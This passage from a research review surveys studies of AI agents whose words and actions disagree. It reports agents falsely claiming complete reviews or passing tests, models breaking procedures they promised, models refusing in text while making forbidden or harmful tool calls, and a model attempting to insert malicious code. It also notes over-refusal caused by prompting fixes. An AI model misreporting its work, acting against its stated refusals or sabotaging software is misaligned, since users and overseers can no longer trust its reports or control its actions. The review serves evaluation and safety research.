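| State the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +6.4 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +0.7 | +8.8 |
| Detect and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | −5.6 | +0.8 |

Stating the runtime turned many empty promises into honest refusals when the agent had no tools, but it didn't help once the agent had a scheduler. The 6.4-point rise in unanchored promises could be due to chance, since its interval just includes zero. The card removed more failures, but it also made the models decline reminders they could have set. Detect and rewrite had the best results in both setups, although its over-refusal penalty rose to 5.0 points in the memory setup.

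None of the three reliably gets the model to call the tool it has. The paragraph gives facts about the runtime but doesn't instruct the model to use the scheduler. The card does, but models could also comply by declining, and they declined often enough to raise over-refusal while the rate of unanchored promises hardly changed. Detect and rewrite runs after the tool calls and doesn't change them. It can replace "I'll remind you at 9" with a statement that no reminder is set and a suggestion to use a phone alarm. The reply then no longer conflicts with the missing call, but the user still doesn't have a reminder that the agent could have set. Sending the flagged reply back for another pass with the tools switched on might have produced the call, but the researchers didn't test this.

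The result for detect and rewrite is also somewhat inflated, because the same checker selects which replies to rewrite and scores the rewritten versions. If it misses a kind of failure when selecting replies, it will probably miss it again when scoring.

To test the checker, two people labelled 300 of the responses, including 100 that both labelled. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The checker's agreement with them was lower, at 0.70. It caught 92% of the failures they found, but about three in ten of the responses it flagged were not failures in their view (a precision of 0.69). Usually it had labelled an honest refusal or a clarifying question as an empty commitment. If every such disagreement is a false alarm, the failure rate with no tools falls from 45.9% to 31.5%, which is still high. Errors of this size matter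 more for the unanchored promises, where the rates are small, although the checker agreed with people on 98% of the anchoring decisions that could be compared.

### Promises about how to do a task

A user may also care how an agent does a task, such as when an auditor wants an assistant to open every file individually. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares models' promises about such procedures with their tool calls. It covers 2,031 sessions, mostly with six models that are now fairly old: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 24B.

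In the main experiment, each model had 50 files to check and could either read them one at a time or process them together with a batch tool. Under the default wording, no model read any file individually in any of the 60 sessions, yet the models claimed to follow the procedure of reading files individually in at least 90% of the sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times but never followed it. The mismatch here is over which tool the model called, whereas in the reminder examples it is over whether the model called any tool.

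It is unclear how plainly the default wording asked for the procedure, because Shin gives it only as "check these files", which doesn't mention a method. When the instruction included "do NOT batch read", four of the six models read at least 90% of the files individually, but Llama read only 10% that way and GPT-4o still read 0%. The headline figure of 0% may include many cases where a model ignored a vague instruction, which is less serious than ignoring a clear one after agreeing to it.

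Compliance was 0% across all 45 sessions at temperatures of 0 (greedy decoding), 0.7 and 1.0, so random sampling did not cause the mismatch. Removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 74.7%. This shows that most of the models were able to follow the procedure, although reading files individually was then the obvious way left to do the job. A single correction during the session also worked in all 30 sessions under the default wording.

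Compliance varied with the task. The models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of cases when asked to, but masked personal data before analysing it in only 4%, even though that task offered no batch tool as a shortcut. Shin attributes the difference to training in which people rate a model's text without seeing its tool calls. Written reasons improve the text that raters see, but raters wouldn't notice the extra work of masking data first. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it because none of them varied how a model was trained with human ratings.

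Shin also argues that nobody can reliably detect these broken promises from text alone. Nine raters who saw only the replies barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.13), and their majority verdict missed all 15 sessions in which the model had complied. The formal proof is less convincing because it assumes that whatever the text doesn't predict about the model's behaviour is statistically independent of the text, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Language models given the same task were right in 40% to 53% of cases on average, against about 33% for guessing, so the text did contain some evidence. In practice, it is still better to check the tool-call log, because Shin's automatic scoring of it was right at least 95% of the time.

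In the paper's opening example, the model writes "Yes, I will read each file individually" and then makes one batched call. The call contradicts the promise even though the promise was already in the model's input. Conditioning the action on the reply makes agreement possible, but a strong enough tendency to use the batch tool can override the promise.

### Reports of finished work

A model that reports on its work after the tools have run has the results in its input, so it should be able to describe them accurately. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents accurately describe their reviews of a set of files in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, including a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The files fit within every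 model's context window, and the agent is prompted to report how it scoped its review.

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, for 1,140 runs in total. A file counted as read if any tool result contained a single line unique to that file. Even by this very lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs.

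The agents admitted that their work was incomplete in only 19.6% of the incomplete runs, and these runs don't count as mismatches. In 52.8% they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both of these misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The explicit claims, which occurred in 409 runs (35.9% of all runs), are the better figure to compare with false action claims.

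The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it explicitly claimed a full review in 59.0% of its incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 made that claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but left the gap unmentioned in 65.9%. GPT-5.6-luna had the highest combined rate of false claims and omissions, at 96.2%. Counting only explicit false statements would wrongly rank Grok-4.6 as the most honest of the twelve models.

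Dividing the work did not make the reports more honest. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents, separate model instances that each do part of a job and report back. Agents that had to use subagents were more likely to cover every file. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model, and the share rose for the Claude models. The main agent may know only what its subagents reported, and Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The comparison is imperfect because delegation also changes which reviews end up incomplete, and those may be harder to describe honestly.

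The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew to look further.

The rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections larger and more tangled partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made Opus's results look worse. Like Shin, they suspect that the behaviour comes from training that rewards the appearance of success. They note that OpenAI had tried to reduce such claims in its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

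Benchmarks like these use tasks that researchers designed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, instead analysed 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared the agents' stated plans, logs of 355,942 tool calls and final messages to users. Some of the final messages were plainly wrong. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported pushing changes to a remote server, but the log contained no push. A third claimed to have created a pull request when it had only inspected existing work.

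The study doesn't establish how common unsupported claims are. Where simple rules couldn't settle whether the log supported a claim, a language model judged it. Including those verdicts, 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. But when people checked 99 of the model's verdicts, agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.185). The model had accepted 66 of the claims as supported, while the human coding accepted only 36. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore conclude only that the true rate is probably higher than 35.3%.

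The study's firmer result is that reports leave out most of what the agent did. The average report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session, and a model given only the report scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 at reconstructing the log. Most of the omission is ordinary summarising, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. But a report this short gives the user little to check. Reports were about equally sparse whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent's code.

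They also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log (a correlation of 0.55). That would suggest that some false claims arise because the model writes "tests run" when running them was only part of the plan. But part of the correlation follows from how they measured it. A report can score as closer to the plan than to the log only if the agent skipped or reordered planned steps, because otherwise anything in the report that matches the plan matches the log at least as well. Their analysis also reduces every action to one of six types, such as "read" or "execute", so a search through test files and a test run can look identical.

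## Experiments in which one model says one thing and does another

In Tang and colleagues' tests, one model generated both the reply and the tool calls, but not necessarily in the same pass. Researchers have used three test designs to compare models' words with their actions.

| Design | Where the statement and the action come from | What can change between them |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | Researchers ask about an action in one conversation and let the model act in another | The entire input, including the wording of the request |
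| Cross-pass | Researchers compare a session's tool calls with a reply from a later pass | The tool results, which the model receives in between |
| Same-pass | Researchers compare a statement and an action from one uninterrupted generation | Only the tokens the model has generated so far |

Only same-pass tests measure the disagreement that a single structured output could prevent. The best-known rates come from separate runs or cross-pass tests.

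### Separate runs

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 models on 1,225 pairs of multiple-choice questions, called the Words and Deeds Consistency Test. One question in each pair asks directly about an opinion, a value or a piece of theory. The other describes a situation and asks the model to choose between two actions, each matching one answer to the direct question. For example, a model that prefers teaching children to co-operate should, as a summer camp counsellor, choose team challenges over a competitive obstacle course.

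Each question had two options, so a model answering at random would be consistent half the time. GPT-4 Turbo was the most consistent, at 76% of pairs. Most of the other models scored between 60% and 70%, and the two Llama 2 models scored about 50%.

These models are old, and none of them called a tool. The "deed" was only a choice between two descriptions. Some of the pairs are also debatable. In one, a school counsellor steers a struggling student towards skills training, and the test counts this as contradicting the view that children should finish their education before working. A person could reasonably hold that view and give that advice.

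The training experiments in the same paper are more relevant to tool calls. Xu and colleagues trained models to reverse their answers to one type of question, then checked whether answers to the other type changed to match. The effect was weak and unpredictable. If training transfers this poorly from replies to tool calls, a model trained to refuse in its replies could still make the calls.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked for this failure in actual tool calls. They gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests each, once in plain chat and again with tools available. In chat, the models refused 44% to 76% of the requests. With tools, they made unsafe calls for between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they had refused in chat. Command R's rate was low partly because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests. All of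 those calls were unsafe. The requests given with tools also named specific tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a study of a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated replays of the test and found that the model often attacked even in scenarios where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

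A model's answer in one conversation is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in another. But these tests can't show how often a model would contradict a statement it had just generated, because its earlier statement was not in its input when it acted.

### The GAP benchmark

Cartagena and Teixeira took the refusal and the tool calls from the same session. In February 2026 they tested six models as assistants in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had four or five simulated tools and its own rules about which calls were forbidden. After removing duplicates and errors, they had 17,420 runs, of which 13,533 used adversarial requests and 3,887 used legitimate requests as a control.

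A run is a GAP case if the model requested at least one forbidden tool call but its final message was a refusal that revealed none of the personal data planted in the tools. Fixed rules identify the forbidden calls, and a search for typical refusal phrases identifies the refusals. A model that never refuses has a GAP rate of zero however many forbidden calls it makes, so a low rate isn't evidence of safety.

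Cartagena and Teixeira ran every request with three versions of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The neutral version told the model to use its tools to help. The safety version also told it to check whether an action was authorised, and to explain a refusal instead of making the call. The tool-encouraging version told it to call tools first and use all of them. The table gives the results for the adversarial requests, as percentages of runs.

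| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging | GAP: neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

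Even with the safety prompt, 219 runs (about 5%) were GAP cases, and every model had some. The model made one forbidden call in 167 of them and two in the other 52. Almost half of the GAP cases came from the legal field, where models made relatively few forbidden calls. Cartagena and Teixeira's explanation is that talk of privilege and confidentiality reliably triggers a refusal in the text but doesn't stop the call.

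These rates are low partly because the models often didn't refuse. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 also requested a forbidden call in 211 of its 266 refusals (79.3%). The figure was 7.2% for Claude and ranged from 34.3% to 53.2% for the other models. With the safety prompt, it ranged from 1.0% to 31.3% across all six models. How much a user can trust a refusal therefore depends heavily on the model and on instructions the user doesn't see.

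The wording of the system prompt had an even larger effect on the calls themselves. Between the best and worst prompt, the share of runs without a forbidden call changed by 21 percentage points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2. All six models did better with the safety prompt than with the neutral one. However, a model can also avoid forbidden calls by not using tools, and Claude made no calls in 74% of its neutral runs. Among neutral runs with at least one call, only 11% to 24% were free of forbidden calls across the six models. Not using tools also explains DeepSeek's odd result. When the prompt encouraged tool use, the share of its runs with no calls rose from 7.3% to 35.4%, for reasons Cartagena and Teixeira could not determine.

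Most of the unsafe runs were not GAP cases, because the model's reply agreed with its forbidden tool call. With the neutral prompt, GLM made a forbidden call and passed the personal data on to the user in 57% of runs, compared with 7% in which it made the call but refused in its reply.

### Lumen-bench

Eight months later, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, ran a much larger test, with 30 models and 194,400 trials. They wrote 108 requests for plainly unethical workplace tasks and tested each in five languages, with six levels or kinds of social pressure and two system prompts. The models had 21 general-purpose tools, none of them harmful in itself, so whether a call was harmful depended on its arguments and the request.

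Most trials contained no tool call. In 16,822 trials, about 9% of the total, the tested model called a tool that could do more than read a database, with at least one meaningful argument. OpenAI's o4-mini model then sorted these "substantive-call" cases into four groups. The tested model complied in 86.19% of them, and in 8.57% it carried out the harmful action while refusing or objecting in its text. In 4.07% it used the tool defensively, for instance to report the request to a compliance office, and the remaining 1.17% were unclear.

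The 8.57% is a share of the substantive-call cases. As a share of all trials, refuse-then-execute occurred in about 0.7%. The models also differed enormously:

| Model | Substantive-call cases | Share with a refusal or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 272 | 50.37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,603 | 37.55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,246 | 8.95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3,036 | 4.08% |
| Mistral-Large-2512 | 563 | 0.53% |
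| GPT-4.1-mini | 413 | 0.24% |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, accounts for about two fifths of the refuse-then-execute cases, so the pooled rate is a poor estimate for a typical model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 have no rate because they made no substantive calls. Gemini, at least, could use the tools, since it completed all 110 of the legitimate tasks that Bonás and colleagues set as a comparison.

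A system prompt with ethical instructions reduced harmful actions from 13.64% of trials to 2.76%. But a larger share of the remaining substantive calls came with a refusal or objection than under the neutral prompt. This was true in all five languages, though the increase was slight in English and Spanish. In Mandarin the share rose from 10.28% to 40.00%, and Llama-3.1-8B again produced most of the cases.

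The judge's refuse-then-execute label is not very precise. One of the researchers, a native Portuguese speaker, labelled 83 Portuguese cases and agreed with 14 of the 21 to which the judge had given this label, a precision of 0.667. Of the other seven, the researcher thought the model had simply complied in three, the purpose of the call was unclear in three, and the model had used the tool defensively in one.

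The judge also missed cases, so the true rate could be higher than 8.57%. The researcher found refusals or objections in 2 of the 24 cases that the judge had labelled as plain compliance. Adjusting for both kinds of error gives an estimate of 12.89%, with an interval from 4.89% to 24.08%. More than half of that estimate comes from the two missed cases, because compliance is by far the largest group. The estimate also assumes that the judge makes the same errors in the other four languages. Two other judge models, applied to a sample of the same responses, found the pattern about as often as o4-mini did (8.24% and 6.92%, against 8.73%). The pattern is therefore real, but its rate in this test is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

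### What a later refusal shows about a single pass

Cartagena and Teixeira score only the final message for refusals, so the refusal and the forbidden call in a GAP case always come from different passes. They nevertheless describe models as refusing in text while "simultaneously" making forbidden calls.

The judge in Lumen-bench compares the final text with every call in a session, which can contain up to five rounds, so here, too, the text often comes from a later pass than the call. In one published example, Qwen3-14B made an illegal payment, confirmed the payment to the user, and then warned that such payments are prohibited. The judge labelled this as refuse-then-execute, but the user would know that the payment had gone through. Bonás and colleagues themselves describe it as an objection added to an action, not a clear refusal.

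The model receives the tool's result before it writes the final text, and that result can be a good reason to change its decision. The simulated tools in the GAP benchmark return all the data they hold, whatever the query. A model could make an exploratory query, find personal records in the result, and decline to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that some of the 219 cases may have happened this way. They still count the query as a violation, which is reasonable because a real system would already have released the data to the agent. But a message such as "I looked up the records, but I can't share them" would probably count as a refusal too, even though it accurately describes what the model did.

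The two benchmarks show that a model can refuse in its reply when its own forbidden call is already in its input. This fits the probability argument, in which an output can depend on an earlier one without agreeing with it. The benchmarks don't show how often a model would refuse and act within one pass, so a developer can't use the 5% or the 8.57% to estimate how often mismatches would remain with a single structured output.

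However, these experiments point to a limit of generating the reply and tool call in one structured output. When a task needs a second pass, the model can write a conflicting reply in that pass, whatever format it used in the first.

### Statement and action in the same pass

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, provide a closer test of refuse-then-execute. They gave seven open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a single tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests came with a fixed web address, so the model only had to decide whether to fetch the page. When a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. They counted refusals in the same model turn as the call, which probably means the model generated both in the same pass.

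Their other results support that interpretation. On average across the models, 74.5% of the calls led to an answer that a judge rated as harmful. The remaining answers are too few to account for all the refusals, so some models seem to have written a refusal, fetched the page anyway, and then answered the harmful request.

One in three is a high rate, but it comes from small models using a read-only tool. Fetching a page doesn't cause the harm that the model refused to cause. A call that deletes a file or sends money would contradict a refusal more directly.

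Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found far fewer contradictions when models played Texas Hold'em in a simulator. Under one prompt, the model reasoned step by step, wrote its decision (fold, check, call or raise) on a separate line, and then generated the action in JSON for the simulator to carry out, all in one output. The decision and the action disagreed in 0.3% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.0% for DeepSeek-v4-pro. The DeepSeek run was short, and its interval extends to 4.2%.

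Wang also tried inferring each decision from phrases in the reasoning, such as "should raise", without using the decision line. Measured this way, the disagreement rose to between 22% and 33%. The models had mentioned several possible moves while reasoning, and the software often picked out the wrong one. It couldn't extract any decision from 24% to 56% of the outputs. Measuring say-do mismatch by searching free text for promises or refusals could produce similar errors. A refusal is usually easier to recognise than a poker decision, though. When Cartagena and Teixeira checked their phrase search against a language model, the results matched in 97.1% of cases.

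Several differences could explain why Nawal and colleagues found far more contradictions than Wang did. Wang's models chose one of four words and repeated it in JSON almost immediately, and nothing in their safety training would favour one word in the decision line and another in the action. The models that Nawal and colleagues tested wrote free text, and had probably been trained both to refuse harmful requests and to use a tool when a request calls for one. Wang's poker result suggests that an action will rarely depart from a short, explicit decision label just before it. It isn't evidence about conversational replies, because the models had no user to reply to.

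### Reasoning that does not support the decision

Wang's models nearly always carried out their stated decisions, but those decisions often did not follow from their reasoning. To find out where the errors came from, Wang ran another 50 hands in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write out estimates of its equity (roughly its chance of winning) and the pot odds (the amount it would have to pay to stay in, as a share of the pot after paying) before deciding. The prompt also gave a rule for the model to restate: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

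In 60.6% of 791 decisions, the model made the move that Wang's reference calculation recommended. In 65% of the errors that Wang could interpret, the model drew the wrong conclusion from reasonable estimates and the correct rule. In one hand, it put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25, and correctly worked out that it should raise if its equity was above 0.30. It then wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" that threshold and decided to call, which it did.

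Software that compares the decision with the action would not flag this hand, because both were "call", but both broke the rule that the model had just written down. Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce errors in both directions, whereas in 97% of the misapplied cases the rule required a raise and the model chose something more cautious.

It is less clear whether the cautious move was bad poker. Wang's rule is a deliberate simplification, and a good player would not raise every time the equity exceeds the pot odds by a small margin. The model may have relied on what it learned about poker in training. But it presented its choice as a result of the rule, so its explanation was wrong even if the move was good. Putting the rule in the prompt didn't help in the main experiment either. The three models matched the reference move in 49.3% to 54.6% of decisions when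 given the rule, and this was not the best of the four prompts for any of them.

Some GAP runs show a similar pattern. In one, Claude reasoned that the request was an attempt at manipulation and that it should follow proper security practices. It then reasoned that the tools' own access controls could decide whether the user had permission, and requested four secret credentials. The call contradicted the first part of the reasoning but followed from the last part. This run would also pass a check of whether the action matched the final decision.

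### Disagreement inside the model

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that a model generates text and selects tools through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mainly changed the process for text. They call this the dual pathway hypothesis and present it as unproven. One of their arguments for it is weak. They propose that the safety prompt influenced text more readily than tool calls, citing a comparison in which the calls did not change, but that comparison was between runs with and without software that blocks forbidden calls. The safety prompt reduced forbidden calls in all six models.

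Experiments on the models' internal states suggest that text refusal and tool use are only partly connected. At each step, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers, and researchers can look for a combination of those numbers, called a direction, that tracks a particular property. Gupta and colleagues found a direction associated with refusal in each of their five models. In four of them, its activation was lower when tools were available, and in all five, lower activation predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the activation to its level in plain chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling tools rather than by making its calls safer.

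Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, without training them on tool calls. In the three cases where the model remained willing to use its tool for harmless requests, it made fewer unsafe calls but still made some. This is more encouraging than what Xu and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. If text replies and tool calls came from entirely separate processes, training one would not have changed the other.

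*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, from May 2026, examines models at the last point before they generate anything, looking for a gap between what they know and what they do. On arithmetic, the mismatch rate between needing a tool and calling one was 26.5% to 54.0%. The researchers counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model got it wrong at least once in ten attempts without tools.

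This is a strict standard. Omitting a necessary calculator call is more serious than making an unnecessary one, because it can produce a wrong answer rather than just take extra time. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call in 38.2% of cases and omitted a necessary one in 3.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B omitted a necessary one in 39.0%.

The researchers then trained two simple classifiers, known as linear probes, on a model's internal state. The first predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the second predicted whether it would call the tool. They used the first probe's prediction as a stand-in for what the model "knows" and traced each error to one of two steps: from actual need to that internal signal, or from the signal to the call. In the two models they traced, most errors arose in the second step, where the model acted against a correct internal signal, even when the first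 probe was very confident. The directions for need and for action were also almost unrelated at the position that determines the first generated token.

The evidence doesn't fully support calling this a gap between knowing and doing, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. On arithmetic, the probe may be responding to features that correlate with difficulty, such as the length of the problem. It worked less well on factual questions, where difficulty is harder to see from the wording. Still, the errors show that a model can fail to make a useful tool call before it has written any text, even with no second component whose output could conflict with its own.

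Software can use this information even if the model doesn't. In a further test, the researchers forced the token that starts a tool call whenever the probe predicted that the tool was necessary, and blocked it otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, this reduced the mismatch rate from 41.58% to 9.42% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.83% to 14.75% for Llama-3.1-8B. The improvement was smaller on factual questions, where Qwen's rate fell from 30.49% to 19.92%. The method requires access to the model's internal state, which developers who use a model through a provider's interface usually don't have.

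## What has been observed in deployed robots, voice agents and business software

Companies that sell robots and voice agents build other software around the model, such as translators, parsers and speech synthesizers. This software can make an agent's actions disagree with its reply even when the model generated both in one pass and they matched.

### Commercial robots

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, tested four commercial robots: the humanoids Unitree G1, AgiBot X2 and Booster K1, and the four-legged Unitree Go2. In 133,400 executions across 44 settings, they looked for inputs that made a robot move when the user had not asked it to.

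In the typical design they describe, speech-recognition software turns the user's words into text, and a large language model receives that text with a list of the robot's actions. The model returns a spoken reply and an action command together. With wording added for illustration, its output could look like this:

```json
{
  "speech_reply": "Sure, I'll come a little closer.",
  "action_command": "walk(distance=1)"
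}
```

The model is instructed to set the command to "None" if a request is ambiguous, unsupported or unsafe. The manufacturer's translation software then matches the command to one of the robot's built-in skills, and small models and controllers turn that skill into motor movements. The large model generates a structured output in a single pass, as in the reminder example, but here another component interprets the output before the robot acts.

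Huang and colleagues trace the unwanted movements to three causes. In some cases, the large model interpreted the request correctly but the translation software misread the model's output. The researchers reverse-engineered this software on Unitree robots and found that it can work by pattern matching, searching the output for anything that looks like a command. One user asked a G1 for some text that contained such an expression. The large model wrote the text without issuing a movement command, but the software found the expression and the robot made a punching motion.

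Errors of this kind can also bypass safety checks. If a user directly requests too large a movement, the large model reduces it to a permitted size. But when the same value appeared in code the model had generated, the model treated the value as text and didn't reduce it, and the translator executed it. The Go2 normally asks for confirmation before jumping forward, but not if the large model never recognised a request to jump.

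In other cases the large model misinterpreted the user. After a user criticised an explanation, the large model on a G1 robot produced a reply asking whether the user meant one metre to the left, and the command was to walk minus one metre, presumably backwards. Huang and colleagues classify this as the large model's error because the translator followed that model's interpretation. It is also a say-do mismatch, since the reply was a question and the robot moved before the user answered.

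Most often, the large model understood the words but added a goal the user had never expressed. For example, a user mentioned the idea of a hug to an AgiBot X2. The model answered sensibly, added that it could also perform a hug, and issued the command for one. The reply and the action roughly agreed, but neither matched what the user wanted.

The table counts the inputs that produced each kind of failure.

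| Cause | Robots with their own software | Robots with an added Gemini planner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator misread a correct output | 32 | 46 | 78 |
| Large model misread the user | 34 | 36 | 70 |
| Large model added a goal | 664 | 576 | 1,240 |

Nearly half of these failures come from a setup the researchers assembled themselves. They connected Gemini Robotics ER 2, a Google planning model, to G1 and Go2 robots, using system prompts and action lists they reconstructed. On robots running their own software, translator errors made up only 32 of 730 failures (4.4%).

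The categories of misreading the user and adding a goal overlap. Huang and colleagues use the example of a robot setting off because someone mentioned a place for both, and they don't report how consistently they sorted the cases. Combining the two categories is safer, and attributes 1,310 of the 1,388 failures, or about 94%, to the large model.

A manufacturer could prevent the translator errors by executing only what is in the command field and never searching the reply for commands. Generating the reply and the command together isn't enough, because even if the model correctly writes "None" in the command field, the robot will still move if a later component finds a command in the reply. A classifier that reads a finished reply to decide whether it needs a tool call could similarly mistake text that resembles a commitment for a real one.

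Neither measure would prevent the other 94% of failures, in which the large model itself chose an action the user hadn't requested. A combined output could make the reply and the command match, with both specifying the same wrong action.

The system prompt had a large effect on the number of failures. The Booster K1 comes with several personas, most of which offer the same 19 actions. The researchers found no failures under the Ella persona and 140 under the Alien persona. An engineer who tests a robot under one persona therefore learns little about how it will behave under another.

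The researchers' software was searching for failures. It recorded which inputs made the robot move and made more of its later attempts with similar ones, so these counts are not failure rates for ordinary use. The study's 94.1% figure for the G1 is the share of the robot's listed actions that at least one indirect input could reproduce in replays, not the share of conversations that go wrong. The share of inputs that produced movement is also hard to interpret, because the Go2 responds to nearly every input with some behaviour by default.

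Many failures recur when the same input is replayed, but not every time. The researchers replayed ten previously successful inputs on the G1, unchanged, for a total of 60 trials. The robot repeated the original action in 71.7% of them, did something else in 13.3% and did nothing in 15.0%. An engineer who repeats a failing input only once could wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away.

Someone watching the robot would also miss many of the commands it receives. Of 1,783 commands logged on the G1, a motion-capture system could detect the result of only 831 (46.6%). In another 855 cases the robot couldn't carry out the command in its current state, for example because it was sitting when told to walk. A sitting robot might say it is coming over and issue the matching command without moving, so its reply would agree with its command but not with what it did.

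### Voice agents that speak their tool calls

Developers on two voice platforms have reported agents reading tool calls aloud. Wilson explained that this can happen when the serving software doesn't recognise a call's notation.

In a LiveKit community forum post titled *Strange tool-call output spoken by the assistant*, a developer reported that an agent running on GPT-5.4 spoke what looked like an internal request to send an email, with fields for the recipient, subject and body. The developer first called this a one-off and later said it happened in one call out of five.

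Nobody in the thread established the cause. The developer posted an AI model's suggestion that the software had mixed up pieces of text with pieces of a tool call as they streamed in. The developer's code also edited the text before it reached the speech synthesizer, but a respondent thought that code looked fine. The respondent suggested trying to reproduce the problem with a simpler agent, and the thread ends there. It is also unclear whether the agent sent the emails.

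*Vapi bug speaking tool call outloud instead of exe*, a support thread for the voice platform Vapi, provides better evidence because the developer quoted the model's response. The model wrote a request for a policy-search tool as JSON in the field for ordinary text, and Vapi sent it to the speech synthesizer.

Another participant suspected that the developer's prompt was pushing the model to write JSON. The developer wasn't using JSON mode and said the tool worked most of the time. The quoted response doesn't show whether the model generated the call in the wrong form or OpenAI's serving software failed to recognise it, because Vapi would receive the same text either way.

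Vapi's support staff initially concluded that the tool had run and that only its result was badly formatted. When the developer questioned this, the staff looked again and found that the agent had first spoken the tool call aloud and executed it only later. A check for the expected search anywhere in the session would have passed despite the failure. To detect this kind of mismatch, a developer has to compare the reply with the calls at each turn.

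Such reports can show that a failure occurs and sometimes where in the system it becomes visible, but not how often it occurs, because developers tend to post when something breaks, and "one out of five" could describe five calls or five hundred. They also can't show which design caused the failure, because neither developer ran the same agent under a different design. The same limits apply to the OpenAI forum post about GPT-4.1 returning some messages without a call and some calls without a message.

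The two voice reports suggest one possible advantage of a fixed format with separate reply and action fields. The application could read only the reply field aloud, without having to recognise tool calls by their notation. The model would still have to put the call in the right field, because a schema that accepts any text as the reply would also accept a tool call written inside it.

### Business software

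An agent can call the right tool and still leave the task undone. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent checks the reservation and says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

ThinkingBox is a test environment that checks the database for such failures. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. A second model plays the user and provides some details only when the agent asks for them. Every attempt starts with a fresh copy of the records. When the conversation ends, the software compares the final records with the expected ones, so the agent can make its tool calls in any order that produces the right result. In 30 tasks, a judge model also checks the reply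 for specific points, such as whether the agent told the traveller that a quiet room isn't guaranteed.

The tasks are synthetic, so the results don't show how often deployed agents fail. The test also uses the database as the definitive record of what happened, but a real business's records can be wrong. For example, an email service can accept a message that the recipient's server later rejects, and the sender's records would still show it as sent.

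*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined how many failures would be apparent without the database check. Of the 121,680 attempts it analysed from 12 models, 79,853 failed. The table shows how many of these would have passed weaker checks, each adding a condition to the one before.

| Check | Failed attempts that pass | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
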